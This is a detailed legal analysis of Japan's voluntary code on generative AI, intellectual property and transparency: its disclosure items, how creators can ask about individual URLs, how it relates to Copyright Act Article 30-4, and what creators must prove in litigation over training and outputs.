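Principle 1 calls for the outline disclosure, a page that anyone can read without logging in. The page first gives the model's name and version, release date and revisions, architecture and terms of use, and explains how the company trained it. The architecture item also covers licences from third parties and the hardware and software that users need.

The secretariat has published sample answers in a companion to the code, the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*, subtitled "Specific examples". The sample answer for the architecture is "Transformer architecture", which would describe most current language models. The sample for the training process says that the model learned to predict the next word from a corpus of trillions of tokens, the small units into which such models divide text, and that the company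 then adjusted the model's answers using examples of human preferences. Developers generally train chatbots this way, so the sample reveals little about any particular one.

A company should also describe the types of data it used for training and validation, including material for retrieval-augmented generation, and say whether it crawled the web. The description should cover non-public datasets from third parties, public datasets, data from other sources, and synthetic (computer-generated) data. The company should give the purpose, name and collection period of each crawler, including any that belong to someone else.

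| Item | Government's sample answer | What a reader still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Data type | "Text, images, audio, video" | Which works, and how many of each kind |
| Web crawling | "Conducted" | Which sites and pages |
| Non-public datasets | "Obtained through license agreement" | Who supplied them and what they contain |
| Public datasets | Name of a dataset | Which parts the developer kept |
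| Other data | Name of a data provider | What it supplied and where it got it |
| Synthetic data | Used to improve safety | How much, and which model or works it came from |
| Crawlers | Names and start dates; purpose is to "improve the model" | Which pages they saved, and which of those reached the training dataset |

Two developers that trained on entirely different works could both truthfully give the answers in the middle column. An illustrator would learn from them that a company had crawled the web and used images, but not the titles of any works, whether the company had crawled her site, or how many of her drawings it took.

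She also would not learn at which stage the developer used them. The data items do not distinguish the original training from later fine-tuning, although the choice of works for fine-tuning is better evidence of an enjoyment purpose. A company that trained first on billions of web images and then on a few hundred drawings by one artist could accurately answer "images" for both.

The names of datasets and crawlers are the most useful part, because they give creators something specific to investigate. People can download and search many public datasets, so a dataset's name may let a creator look for her own work without the company's help. A crawler's name lets a site owner search the site's visitor logs for it and block it in future. Finding a match doesn't prove that the company trained on the work, because developers discard much of what they collect.

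Companies have little reason to go beyond the samples. The code refers them to the samples for how much detail to give, and the secretariat told the panel that it regards the samples as the reference form promised in the code. So a company that writes "Conducted" under web crawling has done about what the government asked. Companies may publish more, and the government hopes that disclosures will become standardised as they accumulate.

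The Cabinet Office's April 2026 summary of public comments includes a request for a stricter format with comparable, machine-readable items, which would have made it easier to search many companies' answers at once. Another commenter noted that some businesses considered disclosure at this level meaningless, but disagreed and called it a real deterrent. It might deter a company that would be embarrassed to report that it ignores robots.txt, but requiring an answer such as "Text, images, audio, video" seems less likely to deter anyone.

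The last items in this part concern accountability. As far as is technically possible and reasonable, a company should describe how someone could later trace the decisions made in developing and running the system, who is responsible for those decisions, and how it documents them. The sample answers name a chief AI officer as the person in charge, but for documentation and dealings with outsiders they refer only to the company's own regulations, without explaining what those regulations require.

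### Measures to protect intellectual property

Principle 1 also lists nine measures to protect intellectual property. It asks companies to report the status of each one, a point Watanabe stresses. On a literal reading, a company that ignores robots.txt could satisfy this request by saying so, though Watanabe advises such companies to consider whether they also need to give an explanation.

Three measures concern how companies collect and use data. Companies should respect paywalls and instructions such as robots.txt, publish their policy for each crawler and announce changes. They should try to avoid crawling pirate sites. They should also not infringe others' intellectual property when they use data, including for training, though this measure adds little where Article 30-4 applies.

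The sample answer on piracy follows the Cultural Council's earlier suggestion fairly closely. In it, the company says it reviews information about pirate sites from public bodies, takes measures such as excluding those sites, and exchanges information with rights holders' organisations. The company does not say which sites it has excluded or what it did with pirated copies it had already collected.

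A fourth measure is to keep training logs "for a certain period of time". The sample answer, "Keep logs for the duration of use", does not specify whose use or of what. A footnote in the code cites the government's *AI Business Guidelines*, which advise companies deciding how long to keep logs to consider, among other things, how useful the logs would be in establishing liability for damages. The public cannot see the logs, but a developer that has deleted them may be unable to answer a creator's question later.

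Three more measures apply to outputs. As far as possible, companies should use technical means to prevent infringing output and mark generated content with digital watermarks or a system such as C2PA, a standard for recording where a file came from. They should also tell users not to use outputs that appear to infringe someone's rights. The sample answer about prevention mentions "a filtering function" but not what the filter detects or how often it fails.

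The remaining two are organisational. A company should adopt an intellectual-property policy, state who is responsible for it, and publish a summary of its review at least once a year. It should also provide a contact point for rights holders, with requirements as clear as possible, and keep records of its responses. The contact point may be the most practical item on the page for creators, because they can use it to report a particular output and the code lets companies handle individual inquiries through such existing channels.

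### Trade secrets and security

The code does not oblige a company to reveal sensitive information. The Japanese final draft defines this as only trade secrets and information related to safety and security, so a company could not properly call something sensitive merely because it is embarrassing. The provisional English translation describes sensitive information as "including" these two kinds, which makes the category sound open-ended.

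The definition still leaves companies a lot of room to withhold information. When a panel member asked about companies that would lose a technical advantage by disclosing something, the secretariat replied that this seemed close to a trade secret. Developers can say the same of almost any detailed account of their training data, since the choice and mixture of data affect how well a model performs. The secretariat said that a company relying on the carve-out should give that as its explanation and cannot just leave the item blank.

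Answers as general as the samples contain little that a company would need to protect, since saying that its data includes text and images reveals no secret. The carve-out becomes more important if a company considers disclosing further detail, or if a creator asks about a particular page.

The samples contain only one example of an explanation, about a company that licensed a model from a third party. The company declines to name the licensor because of a confidentiality clause and because the matter is at the core of its business. The second reason sets a weak example, since a company could give it for nearly everything in the outline. Okumura, another panel member, said one example was not enough and asked for more, including for individual inquiries. The secretariat said it would be difficult to add any immediately but that it would work on them through a list of frequently asked questions.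 The government adopted the code a week later with only the one example.

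## How can someone ask whether a particular page was used?

Principles 2 and 3 of the code let people ask an AI company about a particular web address, but not whether a particular drawing, song or article was in its training data. Principle 2 is for people taking or preparing legal action, and Principle 3 is for users of the AI system, who must promise not to use the answer to start a legal claim.

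The provisional English translation garbles several of the conditions, so the Japanese final draft is again the better guide.

### Who may ask under Principle 2

Principle 2 is for people who are using, or preparing to use, a lawsuit, mediation or another legal procedure to protect their rights or "legally protected interests" in a work. After the public consultation, the secretariat added a list of works, including films, music, literature, photographs, manga, animation and computer games, to make clear that the principle concerns intellectual property. Legally protected interests go beyond copyright, so an artist preparing the kind of ordinary tort claim that the Cultural Council left open could probably ask too.

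A lawyer, or anyone else the law allows to represent a party in court, can ask on a client's behalf. An illustrators' association that holds no rights in its members' drawings apparently can't, so it couldn't make one bulk request for all its members.

A creator need not have filed anything yet, but she must give the company enough reason to believe that she is preparing a claim. The Cabinet Office's English translation wrongly puts this burden on "the requesting generative AI businesses". In the Japanese text, the person asking gives the reasons and the company considers them. The code doesn't list acceptable evidence, though a letter from a lawyer would presumably help. This requirement is awkward for a creator who only wants to find out whether she has a case, because she must already be preparing a claim before she can ask.

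An illustrator suing a person who published an infringing picture might ask the company whose AI system generated it about the training data, to show dependence. The company has less to lose by answering if it isn't her opponent. If it is, its answer could help her case, and the code lets it decide how to respond in light of its litigation strategy.

Atsushi Okada, a member of the expert panel, still doubted on 18 August that companies would answer voluntarily when a dispute was under way or imminent. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, the secretariat replied that the AI company would not always be the defendant, and that in some foreign lawsuits AI companies had agreed to disclose information without discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial. This reply would give little reassurance to a creator who wants to challenge the training itself, because her opponent would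 then be the developer.

### What the request must contain

A request under Principle 2 has to meet three conditions:

1. It gives reasons showing that the person asking qualifies.
2. It states what the answer is for, and the person pledges not to use it for anything else.
3. It identifies the URL or similar item, and the circumstances that led the person to ask about it.

Because of the pledge, a creator who names a lawsuit against one company as her only purpose could not properly use the answer in a press campaign, or pass it to other artists whose work is on the same site. The code does not prohibit her from stating more than one purpose. It sets no penalty for breaking the pledge, although a company might argue that the pledge is a contract.

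In the code's typical example, a creator makes the request because she has found AI output identical or similar to her work. Principle 2 doesn't require this. A creator who objects to training but has no such output might instead point to visitor logs showing the company's crawler. The company would decide whether that was reason enough.

### Which data the question covers

The inquiry covers data used for "training or validation purposes", whether the company crawled it, obtained it privately from a third party, took it from a public dataset, generated it or collected it some other way. The principle does not mention retrieval-augmented generation, but its Japanese text describes the data with the same phrase as Principle 1, where the phrase expressly includes material for retrieval. A newspaper could therefore argue that it may also ask about articles in a retrieval database.

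Many companies build services on someone else's model and may not know what the developer trained it on. A provider that can't answer should name the model's developer so the creator can ask them instead. The English translation mistakenly makes this depend on what "the requesting party" can provide, rather than on what the company that received the request can provide.

However, a provider could refuse to name the developer on grounds of confidentiality, as in the secretariat's sample explanation under Principle 1. The creator would then have nobody else to ask. Even if she learns who the developer is, it may not have accepted the code.

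### A web address, not a work

Suppose an illustrator finds an AI picture that closely resembles a drawing she posted on her website. Principle 2 only lets her ask about the web address, not whether the developer trained on the drawing itself. In the code's typical example, a creator gives the URL of the page that shows her work. She asks whether the page's domain (the part of the address that identifies the whole website) was within the range of the company's crawler, or among the sources of training data that the company got from third parties.

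The Cabinet Office added footnote 2 to explain that it does not envisage creators using the principle to ask the broader question of whether their work itself was among the material crawled. In the Japanese draft, the footnote refers readers to the typical example in the code's own detailed provisions. In the English translation, this became "typical terms of service examples", so an English reader could wrongly conclude that companies' terms of service set the limit.

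Okumura thought that even the Japanese footnote was hard to follow. At the 18 August meeting he said he took it to mean that a person may ask whether the URL is in the data, but not whether the data contains anything resembling the work. The secretariat confirmed this. Okumura suggested a clearer contrast between what people may and may not ask. The Cabinet Office's translation of the final code includes the words "beyond the scope of Principle 2 Reference Information", which have no counterpart in the draft. The secretariat therefore probably took up his suggestion, but the limit stayed the same.

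A submission to the expert panel in April 2026 argued that a URL in a request identifies the work, not necessarily the place the company took it from. It argued that companies should therefore check in good faith whether their data included videos or other material containing the work, even if it came from elsewhere, and proposed stating this explicitly in the principle or a note. The Cabinet Office later added a note, but it took the narrower view.

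There are practical reasons for the narrower view. A company can find a domain in a list of crawled addresses with a simple text search. Finding one drawing among billions of images is harder, especially if people have cropped, resized or reposted it. Principle 2 also limits inquiries to items that the company can easily access and check. A developer that bought a dataset without records of each file's source may have nothing to look up.

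But an answer about a domain doesn't settle whether a particular work was used. A "yes" is quite informative if the domain is the illustrator's own site and contains only her drawings, but almost uninformative if it is a platform she shares with millions of other users. In either case, the crawler may have missed her page, or the developer may have discarded it before training. A "no" isn't conclusive either, because the developer may have collected a reposted copy from another site. Image files are also often stored on a different domain from the page that displays them, and the illustrator could ask about that domain only if she knew it.

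Companies are free to check for the exact page rather than only the domain. The principle itself refers to URLs, and only the example narrows the question to a domain. The detailed provisions also call for answers that are as detailed and easy to understand as possible. A company that checks the exact page would be following the code more fully, but one that checks only the domain could still point to the example to justify its answer.

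The limit matters less when the address belongs to a pirate site. Principle 2 lets people ask about websites other than their own, so a novelist whose book was never lawfully online could give the address of a pirated copy. If the company confirmed that it had crawled the site, that would not prove that it took her novel, but it would be relevant to whether the company knowingly collected pirated works. Some members of the Cultural Council's subcommittee would treat knowing collection as a reason to apply the proviso.

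The code is less clear about what someone can do when no web address is available. It refers to "URLs or other information" but gives no example of the other information. The catalogue number of a book in a known dataset might qualify if the company could search for it easily.

### Principle 3, for users of the system

Principle 3 applies when, for example, a designer generates an image for a poster and then notices something very similar on another person's website. If the developer trained on that site, the designer has more reason to fear that the image depends on the earlier work and infringes copyright. The designer can send the company the image, the prompt, the intended use and the address of the similar picture, and ask whether the site's domain was in the crawl or among third-party sources. Footnote 3 sets the same limit as footnote 2, so the designer can't ask whether the similar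 picture itself was in the data.

The designer can ask without being in a dispute. In return, the designer pledges to use the answer only for the stated purpose, and not for litigation, mediation or alternative dispute resolution (settling a dispute outside the courts).

The pledge is narrower in the Japanese draft than in the English translation. The Japanese rules out using the answer to file a lawsuit or to apply for mediation or ADR, so a designer sued by the illustrator might still be able to use a "no" in defence. The English refers to litigation in general, which seems to rule this out.

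A creator could also ask as a user. An illustrator who isn't ready to prepare a claim could generate a picture resembling her own work, send in the prompt and ask about her website under Principle 3. If the answer was "yes", her pledge would prevent her from using it to sue. The code doesn't expressly prevent her from asking again under Principle 2 once she is preparing a claim, but the company could object that she was breaking her pledge by relying on the first answer to start proceedings.

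| | Principle 2 | Principle 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Someone taking or preparing legal action over a work, or their legal representative | Someone who generated content with the system or service |
| How they show that they qualify | Reasons to believe that they are taking or preparing legal action | The output and the prompt |
| Address in the typical example | The page where the creator's own work appears | A page with content identical or similar to the output |
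| Pledge | To use the answer only for the stated purpose | The same, and not to use it to start litigation, mediation or ADR |
| What they may ask | Whether the address is in the data or its sources; if a provider cannot answer, who developed the model | The same |
| Likely use of the answer | Supporting a claim | Deciding whether the output is safe to use |

Principle 3 seems easier for companies to accept because the person asking is a customer who has promised not to use the answer to start a case. In the Japanese draft, the remark about litigation strategy appears under Principle 2 but not Principle 3, and the secretariat confirmed to Okumura that the promise was part of the reason. The English translation includes the remark under both principles.

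### Fees, limits and timing

To prevent abuse, companies may charge a fee for inquiries or limit how many they accept in a given period. They should not set a fee or limit that deters people from asking, makes asking difficult or leads them to give up. The code gives no figures for either. A limit of a few requests a year might be enough for an illustrator with one website but would be of little use to a publisher with works on hundreds of sites.

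Companies have no deadline for answering, but they should try to respond promptly within a reasonable period and, under Principle 2, without hindering the requester's pursuit of their rights. Someone whose time to sue is running out would have good grounds to ask for a quick reply.

### Which refusals count as an explanation

A company may cite technical impossibility as its reason for not answering inquiries if it gives the necessary grounds. The secretariat added this rule after the public consultation, and a panel member who spoke for start-ups asked whether a small company could cite a lack of money instead. According to the minutes, the secretariat replied that it would be hard to accept cost alone as a reason. It said that companies have to meet various social norms while running a business, and that it expected them to cover this expense in the same way.

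It did leave open that access might be practically impossible when the necessary technology is so expensive that only a few companies can obtain it, and each company would have to judge that for itself. Under the Japanese text, companies should also publish a policy for responding to requests that takes account of cost and technical problems to avoid an excessive burden, though the English omits the words about the burden. Cost therefore seems a better reason to charge a fee or require a standard form than to refuse every inquiry.

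Sensitive information is a separate ground for declining to answer. The secretariat told the panel that a trade secret could not serve as the "necessary grounds" for technical impossibility. A company that says it is technically unable to answer has to support that claim, while one that relies on secrecy may be able to answer. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, welcomed the protection for sensitive information in a comment dated 20 August 2026.

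It is debatable whether a yes-or-no answer about one domain would reveal a trade secret. One answer discloses very little about how a developer chose its data, but thousands might let a competitor reconstruct much of its crawl list, and the pledge about purpose offers only partial protection against that. Companies can, however, limit the number of requests. Under the code, they should also consider and discuss a request sincerely even when they think a trade secret is involved, so a blanket refusal on grounds of secrecy is hard to reconcile with the code.

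A company that has no system for answering inquiries must say so and say when one will be ready, taking the size of its business into account. The code sets no deadline, so a company could choose a distant date, although readers could see from its annual updates whether it kept postponing that date.

A more general passage also allows companies to decline to follow any principle for reasons "such as" a poor fit with technical reality, provided they make a sufficient effort to gain the understanding of rights holders and users. No government body will decide whether they have met that condition. 春夏冬 reported that Google and the Japanese AI company ABEJA, which both filed on the first day, said they would not answer rights holders' inquiries about individual URLs.

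Even a company that accepts Principle 2 can turn down a particular request, for instance because it doubts that the person is preparing a claim. The code provides no appeal, but it refers people to civil procedures for obtaining evidence, such as asking the court to order the other side to produce documents.

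## Does the code narrow what Article 30-4 permits?

The code does not narrow Article 30-4, because only the Diet can amend a statute and the code states that it is not legally binding. A developer that ignores the code may copy works for training as freely as before. Developers that accept and follow it, however, observe limits that Article 30-4 does not impose. Those that accept it but don't comply could face indirect legal consequences, though these are largely untested.

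### The code's legal basis

The code draws on the "spirit" of the AI Promotion Act, a 2025 statute that mainly encourages AI research and use. In January 2026 the Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, asked the government to specify which article of the Act the code was based on, but the adopted text doesn't cite one.

Okumura had suggested an answer at the expert panel's December 2025 meeting. According to the minutes, the Cabinet Office's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第10回）* (2025), he pointed to Article 3(4) of the AI Promotion Act, which includes a basic principle against infringing copyright and other rights, and to Article 7, under which businesses should follow the Act's principles. He considered these provisions very abstract and saw the code as giving examples of what companies could do under the Act, which has no penalties. Even on this view, the AI Promotion Act does not make more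 kinds of copying unlawful, because the Copyright Act, including Article 30-4, determines what infringes copyright.

Neither the final Japanese draft nor the English translation of the adopted code mentions Article 30-4 or the Copyright Act, although both cite articles of the Code of Civil Procedure. On 20 August the Business Software Alliance asked the government to state in the code that Article 30-4 permits copying for data analysis and that the Agency for Cultural Affairs had not changed its interpretation. The government adopted the code five days later without adding either statement.

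That omission is poor evidence that the government wanted to restrict the exception. Watanabe, who explained the final draft to companies, thinks it leaves Article 30-4 unchanged and adds transparency. In his view, the drafters avoided deciding what counts as infringement and dealt only with what companies should be able to explain about their training. But a developer can't cite the code as confirmation that its training is lawful.

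### Where the code asks for more than the statute

An item in Principle 1 asks companies not to infringe intellectual property, including in AI development and training. It adds no restriction where Article 30-4 makes the training lawful. The Business Software Alliance worried that readers would treat lawful training as infringement. It wanted the government to delete or amend the item, or at least remove the words about development and training.

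The government kept those words, which are accurate because training can infringe copyright when it falls outside the exception. Leaving training out of the item could have suggested that it never infringes.

The code goes furthest beyond the statute on robots.txt and paywalls. Article 30-4 lets a developer ignore robots.txt unless the proviso applies, but the code calls for companies to follow it and to publish their policy for each crawler.

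This lets a photographer look up the name of a company's crawler, block it in her robots.txt file and expect the company to comply if its policy says it will. If a company with such a policy crawls her site anyway, it has broken the policy, but that alone does not give her a copyright claim. Watanabe thinks the code lists both paywalls and robots.txt so that companies will respect technical barriers as well as the wishes of owners who leave their material open but refuse crawlers.

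At an April hearing, the commercial broadcasters' association asked for a broader rule, under which companies could not use a site for training or retrieval without permission if the rights holder had objected (Cabinet Office, *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第12回）*, 2026). The adopted item covers only access restrictions and machine-readable instructions, so a sentence on an artist's profile saying "no AI training" would probably not count. A robots.txt file also has no effect on copies that other people have posted elsewhere, or copies that a crawler saved before the owner added the instruction.

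Under the code, companies should also try to avoid crawling pirate sites, which goes beyond Article 30-4. This provision is broader than the advice in the General Understanding in one respect, because it applies regardless of what the company knows, but it calls only for an effort. It covers crawling and doesn't directly address buying a dataset that somebody else assembled from pirated books.

Respecting robots.txt would not solve the problem of pirated copies. Fukui, a member of the expert panel, said in December that almost no pirate sites had a robots.txt file when he checked about a year earlier. He added that these sites also remove paywalls. The item on piracy therefore protects works that the owner's technical measures cannot protect. It may still miss many unauthorised copies, since the broadcasters reported large numbers on major platforms and social media as well as on pirate sites.

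Article 30-4 does not require developers to record what they copy. The code asks companies to keep training logs for a certain period. The recording industry wanted it to also specify the logging method, frequency and retention period, but the government did not add these details. Okumura stressed in December that under Principle 1 a company only has to disclose that it keeps logs and what kind, not the logs themselves.

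Developers may have to change their practice even to keep a record of the pages they download. The AI company ABEJA, speaking for a group of 11 start-ups at the April hearing, said that a developer crawling a newspaper's site typically enters only the address of its home page. The crawler then follows links and downloads the articles. As far as ABEJA knew, common crawlers do not automatically record the address of each page they download. If that is right, a developer could truthfully say that it kept a log of the training run without having a list of the pages in its dataset.

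**Filtering outputs.** The code also asks companies to use technical measures, as far as possible, to prevent their systems from generating infringing material. Article 30-4 neither permits infringing outputs nor requires a filter, so this request doesn't restrict developers' freedom to train. As a general approach, Takenaka, another panel member, preferred fairly light rules for training and strict action against infringing outputs.

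The version of this item that the secretariat presented on 12 December did not include "as far as possible". Okumura objected that no technology could reduce infringement to zero, and the secretariat added the phrase to the draft it published for comment later that month. A good filter may even help a developer stay within Article 30-4, because it could be evidence that the developer had no enjoyment purpose.

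### A voluntary opt-out or existing practice?

The item on robots.txt arguably introduces by agreement the opt-out that the Diet did not include in Article 30-4. The Business Software Alliance made a broader complaint in January. It argued that companies that obey the law should be able to expect no further demands, even voluntary ones, and that the code could make Japanese copyright law less effective in promoting AI.

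When a company accepts and follows the item, the result for a site owner is close to an opt-out in practice, but the owner can't hold other companies to it. Fukui described the code as voluntary in two senses, because a company can decline to accept it, and one that accepts can often explain instead of complying. He thought a duty to respect robots.txt would require amending copyright law, which would hardly be necessary if the code had already created an opt-out.

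On the opposite view, the code mostly records what responsible companies already do. Fukui recalled that many people at the panel's previous meeting had said Japanese companies already followed at least some of the code's important points. Nakahara, another panel member, considered its requirements very basic for an AI company. The Business Software Alliance said that AI developers already take steps to keep content from pirate sites out of training, and that many use output filters, hidden instructions to the model and contract terms to reduce the risk of infringing copies.

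These are general statements, partly from an industry group arguing that the code was unnecessary, and they don't show how many companies take such steps or how well the steps work. But Yosuke Okada, who speaks for AI companies on the panel and is not the lawyer Atsushi Okada, said in December that complying with the draft as written would be quite difficult. He knew of companies with copyright policies but few that published them. By August he found the revised code easier to follow, but he still had doubts about robots.txt and digital watermarks. He associated the robots.txt item with the EU's AI Act, which the Japanese code no longer cited as a model, and he thought watermarking was not yet technically established.

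So the existing-practice view seems most plausible for output filters and for avoiding well-known pirate sites, and least plausible for detailed logs and published crawler policies. Publishing a practice also changes it somewhat, because a company that follows the code should announce when it stops obeying robots.txt, whereas before it could have stopped without telling anyone. The announcement gives site owners a chance to put up a paywall or take their work down.

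### Could an acceptance statement matter in court?

There is no known Japanese ruling on the code's legal effect, and companies could not file acceptance notices until 26 October 2026. A claimant might try to use a company's acceptance statement as evidence of negligence or as a promise that somebody relied on.

In Japan, a copyright owner seeking damages must show that the infringer acted intentionally or negligently, though an injunction requires neither. Negligence matters only if there is an infringement. If Article 30-4 covers the training, a developer's failure to obey robots.txt or keep logs, however careless, does not make the training an infringement.

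The code could matter more in a case about outputs. Suppose a company accepts the code and announces that it filters infringing images, but then switches the filter off to save money. If its system reproduces a character and a court holds the company responsible for the infringement, the character's illustrator could argue that the company knew what precautions were reasonable and failed to take them. Her argument would be weaker against a company that never accepted the code. She could still cite the code as evidence of what a careful developer does, but the company could reply that it is voluntary and allows exceptions. A court would probably give the code more weight if most developers followed it.

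The same evidence can help a defendant. A company with a working filter, clear records and a prompt complaints procedure could use them to show that it took care. The code does not guarantee that companies which follow it will be safe from copyright claims, so such evidence would be only one factor.

A copyright owner seems unlikely to succeed by arguing only that ignoring robots.txt is more "unreasonable" under the proviso now that respecting it is part of a government code. The proviso is about harm to the owner's interests, and the copying causes the same harm whether or not the developer has accepted the code. The owner would probably need something else, such as evidence of a plan to sell a database for analysis.

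A company's false statement about its training practices could lead to a legal claim even if the training was lawful. For example, a publisher might leave its articles open because a company announced that its crawler obeyed robots.txt, and later find that the crawler had copied them despite an instruction not to. The publisher could bring an ordinary tort claim, but it would have to identify a legally protected interest and a loss, which would both be difficult if Article 30-4 allowed the copying.

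A customer who bought the service because of the statement may have a stronger claim, particularly if the statement formed part of the contract. But a general notice on a website doesn't necessarily become a contractual promise. The company could also point out that the code calls for an explanation, not compensation, from those who fail to carry out a principle.

Watanabe doesn't predict how courts would treat such statements, but he warns companies against accepting the code before they are ready, because they may be unable to explain what they have announced. He also advises them not to let an employee tell a rights holder "we did not train on it" before anyone has checked. He wants the legal, technical and customer-service departments to first agree on what they can verify.

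### Contracts, tenders and stock exchange listings

Private contracts are the simplest way to make parts of the code binding. Watanabe suggests that companies buying AI services ask for a warranty that the supplier obtained its training data lawfully, an assurance that it did not train on pirate sites, and compensation if outputs infringe someone's rights. He also recommends a clause requiring the supplier to help answer rights holders' inquiries.

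Of these, the assurance about pirate sites would restrict the developer more than Article 30-4 does. A warranty of lawfulness might not add any restriction, since a developer that trained on pirated novels could argue that the exception covered the training. If a supplier breaks such an assurance, the buyer may have a claim, but the novelist is not a party to the contract and normally could not enforce it. She would benefit only indirectly, if enough buyers insisted on such terms for developers to change how they collect data.

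Pressure from the government as a customer could be stronger. The December draft expressed the hope that the government would assess companies' disclosures and create incentives in its own programmes. The Business Software Alliance replied that this could make the voluntary code mandatory in practice. It also warned that using the code in public procurement could conflict with Japan's commitments under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement and other trade agreements, because the code had no clear basis in Japanese law. JEITA, the electronics industry association, similarly said at the April hearing that linking the code to government programmes would give it strong practical force.

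The government removed the passage about incentives before adopting the code. At the 18 August meeting, after the removal, Yosuke Okada still raised the worry about public tenders and stock exchange listing reviews. He argued that the code was new soft law and that insisting on compliance could defeat its purpose. The minutes record no direct reply from the secretariat.

His concern is reasonable, since the adopted text does not prohibit a ministry or the exchange from asking whether a company has accepted the code. But the code does not direct them to ask, and its drafting history suggests that the government backed away from the idea. If a ministry made acceptance a condition of a contract, a developer could still refuse and rely on Article 30-4, but it would lose the contract.

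## What must a creator prove, and would disclosure supply it?

A creator can sue over the copying a developer did to train its model, or over a picture, song or text that the model produced. Disclosure under the code may help her prove part of either claim. If she sues over the training, though, she still has the harder task of showing that Article 30-4 doesn't protect the developer. If she sues over an output, she may not need disclosure, because a court can infer from a very close resemblance that the output was based on her work.

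### Suing over the training

In the Chambers chapter, Abe, Ikubo & Katayama set out what a copyright claimant generally has to prove:

- the material is a work;
- she owns the copyright in it;
- the defendant's material relied on her work;
- the two are similar;
- the defendant did something that copyright controls, such as reproducing the work.

In a claim over training, a creator can prove most of this by showing that the developer saved her drawing. The saved file is an exact copy, so nobody can seriously dispute reliance or similarity. But the copying took place on the developer's computers, and she may have no direct evidence of it.

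Once the creator has proved the copying, the developer can raise Article 30-4 as a defence. According to the firm, the developer pleads that it had no enjoyment purpose, and the creator may then reply that the proviso applies. This order favours creators less than it seems to. The developer has to justify itself first, but that is easy in practice because the subcommittee under the Agency for Cultural Affairs treats copying for AI training as data analysis, which Article 30-4 lists as a non-enjoyment use.

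The creator may answer that the developer also wanted the model to reproduce her drawings. The exception applies only when there is no enjoyment purpose, so under the article's wording the developer should lose if the evidence on this point is evenly balanced. But no known judgment confirms this, and a court is unlikely to find a second purpose without facts to support it. The creator will have to produce those facts, since the developer has no reason to.

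How easy it is to find evidence for the proviso may depend on the argument. A publisher knows whether it sells a database for analysis, but only the developer knows whether its staff recognised a source as a pirate site.

An inquiry under Principle 2 of the code concerns whether an address is in the data, not why the developer collected it or at which stage of training the developer used it. A "yes" would therefore help the creator prove copying but would provide little evidence of purpose or harm.

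A "yes" might also start a time limit. According to Chambers, a damages claim must be brought within three years of when the injured party learns of the damage and who caused it, and within twenty years of the act. If a creator only suspected a company until it answered her inquiry, the company could argue that the three years began that day.

### Suing over an output

A creator who sues over an output has to prove similarity and dependence. To decide similarity, courts ask whether people can directly perceive the essential expressive features of the earlier work in the later one, a test from the Supreme Court's 2001 Esashi Oiwake judgment. Disclosure of training data doesn't help prove similarity, because the judge only has to compare the two works.

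Dependence is harder to prove. Someone who independently creates the same picture does not infringe, as the Supreme Court held in 1978 in a case about the song *One Rainy Night in Tokyo*. Courts rarely have direct proof that a person worked from an earlier picture, so they infer it from circumstances such as whether the person had a chance to see the picture and how closely the two pictures match.

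Generative AI complicates this because the user may never have seen a work that influenced the model. The Agency for Cultural Affairs' subcommittee dealt with the problem by separating three situations:

- **The user knew the work.** Dependence exists if the user had the system generate something containing the work's creative expression, for example by uploading the picture or typing its title.
- **The user did not know the work, but the model trained on it.** A court will ordinarily presume dependence.
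- **The user did not know the work, and the model did not train on it.** The resemblance is a coincidence and there is no infringement, however close it is.

In the second situation, the presumption applies even if the user did not know of the work, because the user generated the output with a model that had access to it during training.

Ueno traces the argument to a government committee that reported in 2017. Some people told it that if using AI always ruled out dependence, anyone could copy a work by passing it through an AI system, or copy it by hand and falsely claim that AI made it. Others objected that a model may break works down into parameters that retain only ideas, and using another person's ideas isn't infringement. They also feared that if access to a work always proved dependence, defendants could no longer argue that they had created something independently. Koji Okumura has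 since proposed testing dependence by whether the model retained the work's expression or only its ideas.

As a compromise, the subcommittee presumed dependence and let the user rebut it. The user must show that technical measures prevent the model from outputting the creative expression of its training works. For example, the user could point to a filter that blocks outputs sharing expression with those works, or explain convincingly, based on how the whole system operates, why it cannot reproduce them. Some members would not have allowed this rebuttal, because they thought that once a model has learned from a work, safeguards can at most show that the user was not negligent.

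The rebuttal is probably hard to use, because the defendant would be arguing that the model could not have produced the creator's expression when the court already considers the output similar to the creator's work. The defendant would need another explanation for the resemblance, such as that the user's detailed instructions supplied the shared features.

According to AXIES, a court can presume dependence even if a creator can't prove what the model trained on, as long as she proves that the user had access to her work or that the output is highly similar to it. The defendant may then try to show that the work wasn't in the training data. The subcommittee noted that a creator may not need to seek disclosure of the data, because high similarity can be enough.

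Training data therefore matters most when two works are similar enough for infringement but the similarity could still plausibly be a coincidence. Two cartoon foxes with the same unusual coat, pose and background might be an example. Lawmakers abroad have proposed rules presuming that a developer trained on a particular work, but Japan has no such general rule, so the creator would need some evidence of training or of the user's access.

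### Whether the developer is responsible for the output

The user of an AI system is normally the infringer. A developer or provider can also be liable if a court regards it as legally responsible for the infringement, even though someone else typed the prompt. Chambers notes that Japan has no general safe harbour for model providers.

According to the Agency for Cultural Affairs' subcommittee, a company is more likely to be responsible for infringement if its system often generates infringing material, or if it knew that this was likely and did nothing to prevent it. It is less likely to be responsible if it took preventive measures. If the system does not often produce infringing material, the company will probably not be liable even when a user deliberately prompts the system to copy a work.

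Some members thought that a company might sometimes be the one that physically generates the output, and that its safeguards would then not change who had infringed. Another suggestion was that a company that is not the infringer could still be jointly liable for assisting the user. A creator who sues the developer over outputs therefore needs evidence of how the system generally behaves and what the company knew, as well as evidence of the output that harmed her.

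### What a court can order

The table sets out the main remedies.

| Remedy | What the creator must show, besides infringement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction against generating or publishing infringing material | No fault needed | She must define what the defendant has to stop doing |
| Damages | Intention or negligence, and an amount | Japan has no statutory or punitive damages |
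| Return of unjust enrichment | The defendant benefited by using the work without paying | The sum may be only a reasonable licence fee |
| Removal of her work from a dataset | A high likelihood that the developer will use the data again and infringe | The remedy covers future training and leaves the existing model unchanged |
| Filters or blocked prompts | A high likelihood of further infringing outputs | No settled case law on how far courts will go |
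| Deletion of the model | The model is in effect a copy of the work, or only serves to infringe | Courts would not normally order it |

Article 114 of the Copyright Act helps owners prove their loss by letting a court calculate it from the infringer's sales volume, presume that it equals the infringer's profits, or award the equivalent of a licence fee. These methods suit a pirated book better than one drawing among billions of training images. An illustrator would struggle to show which part of a developer's profits came from her drawing, and a licence fee for a single image might not cover her legal fees.

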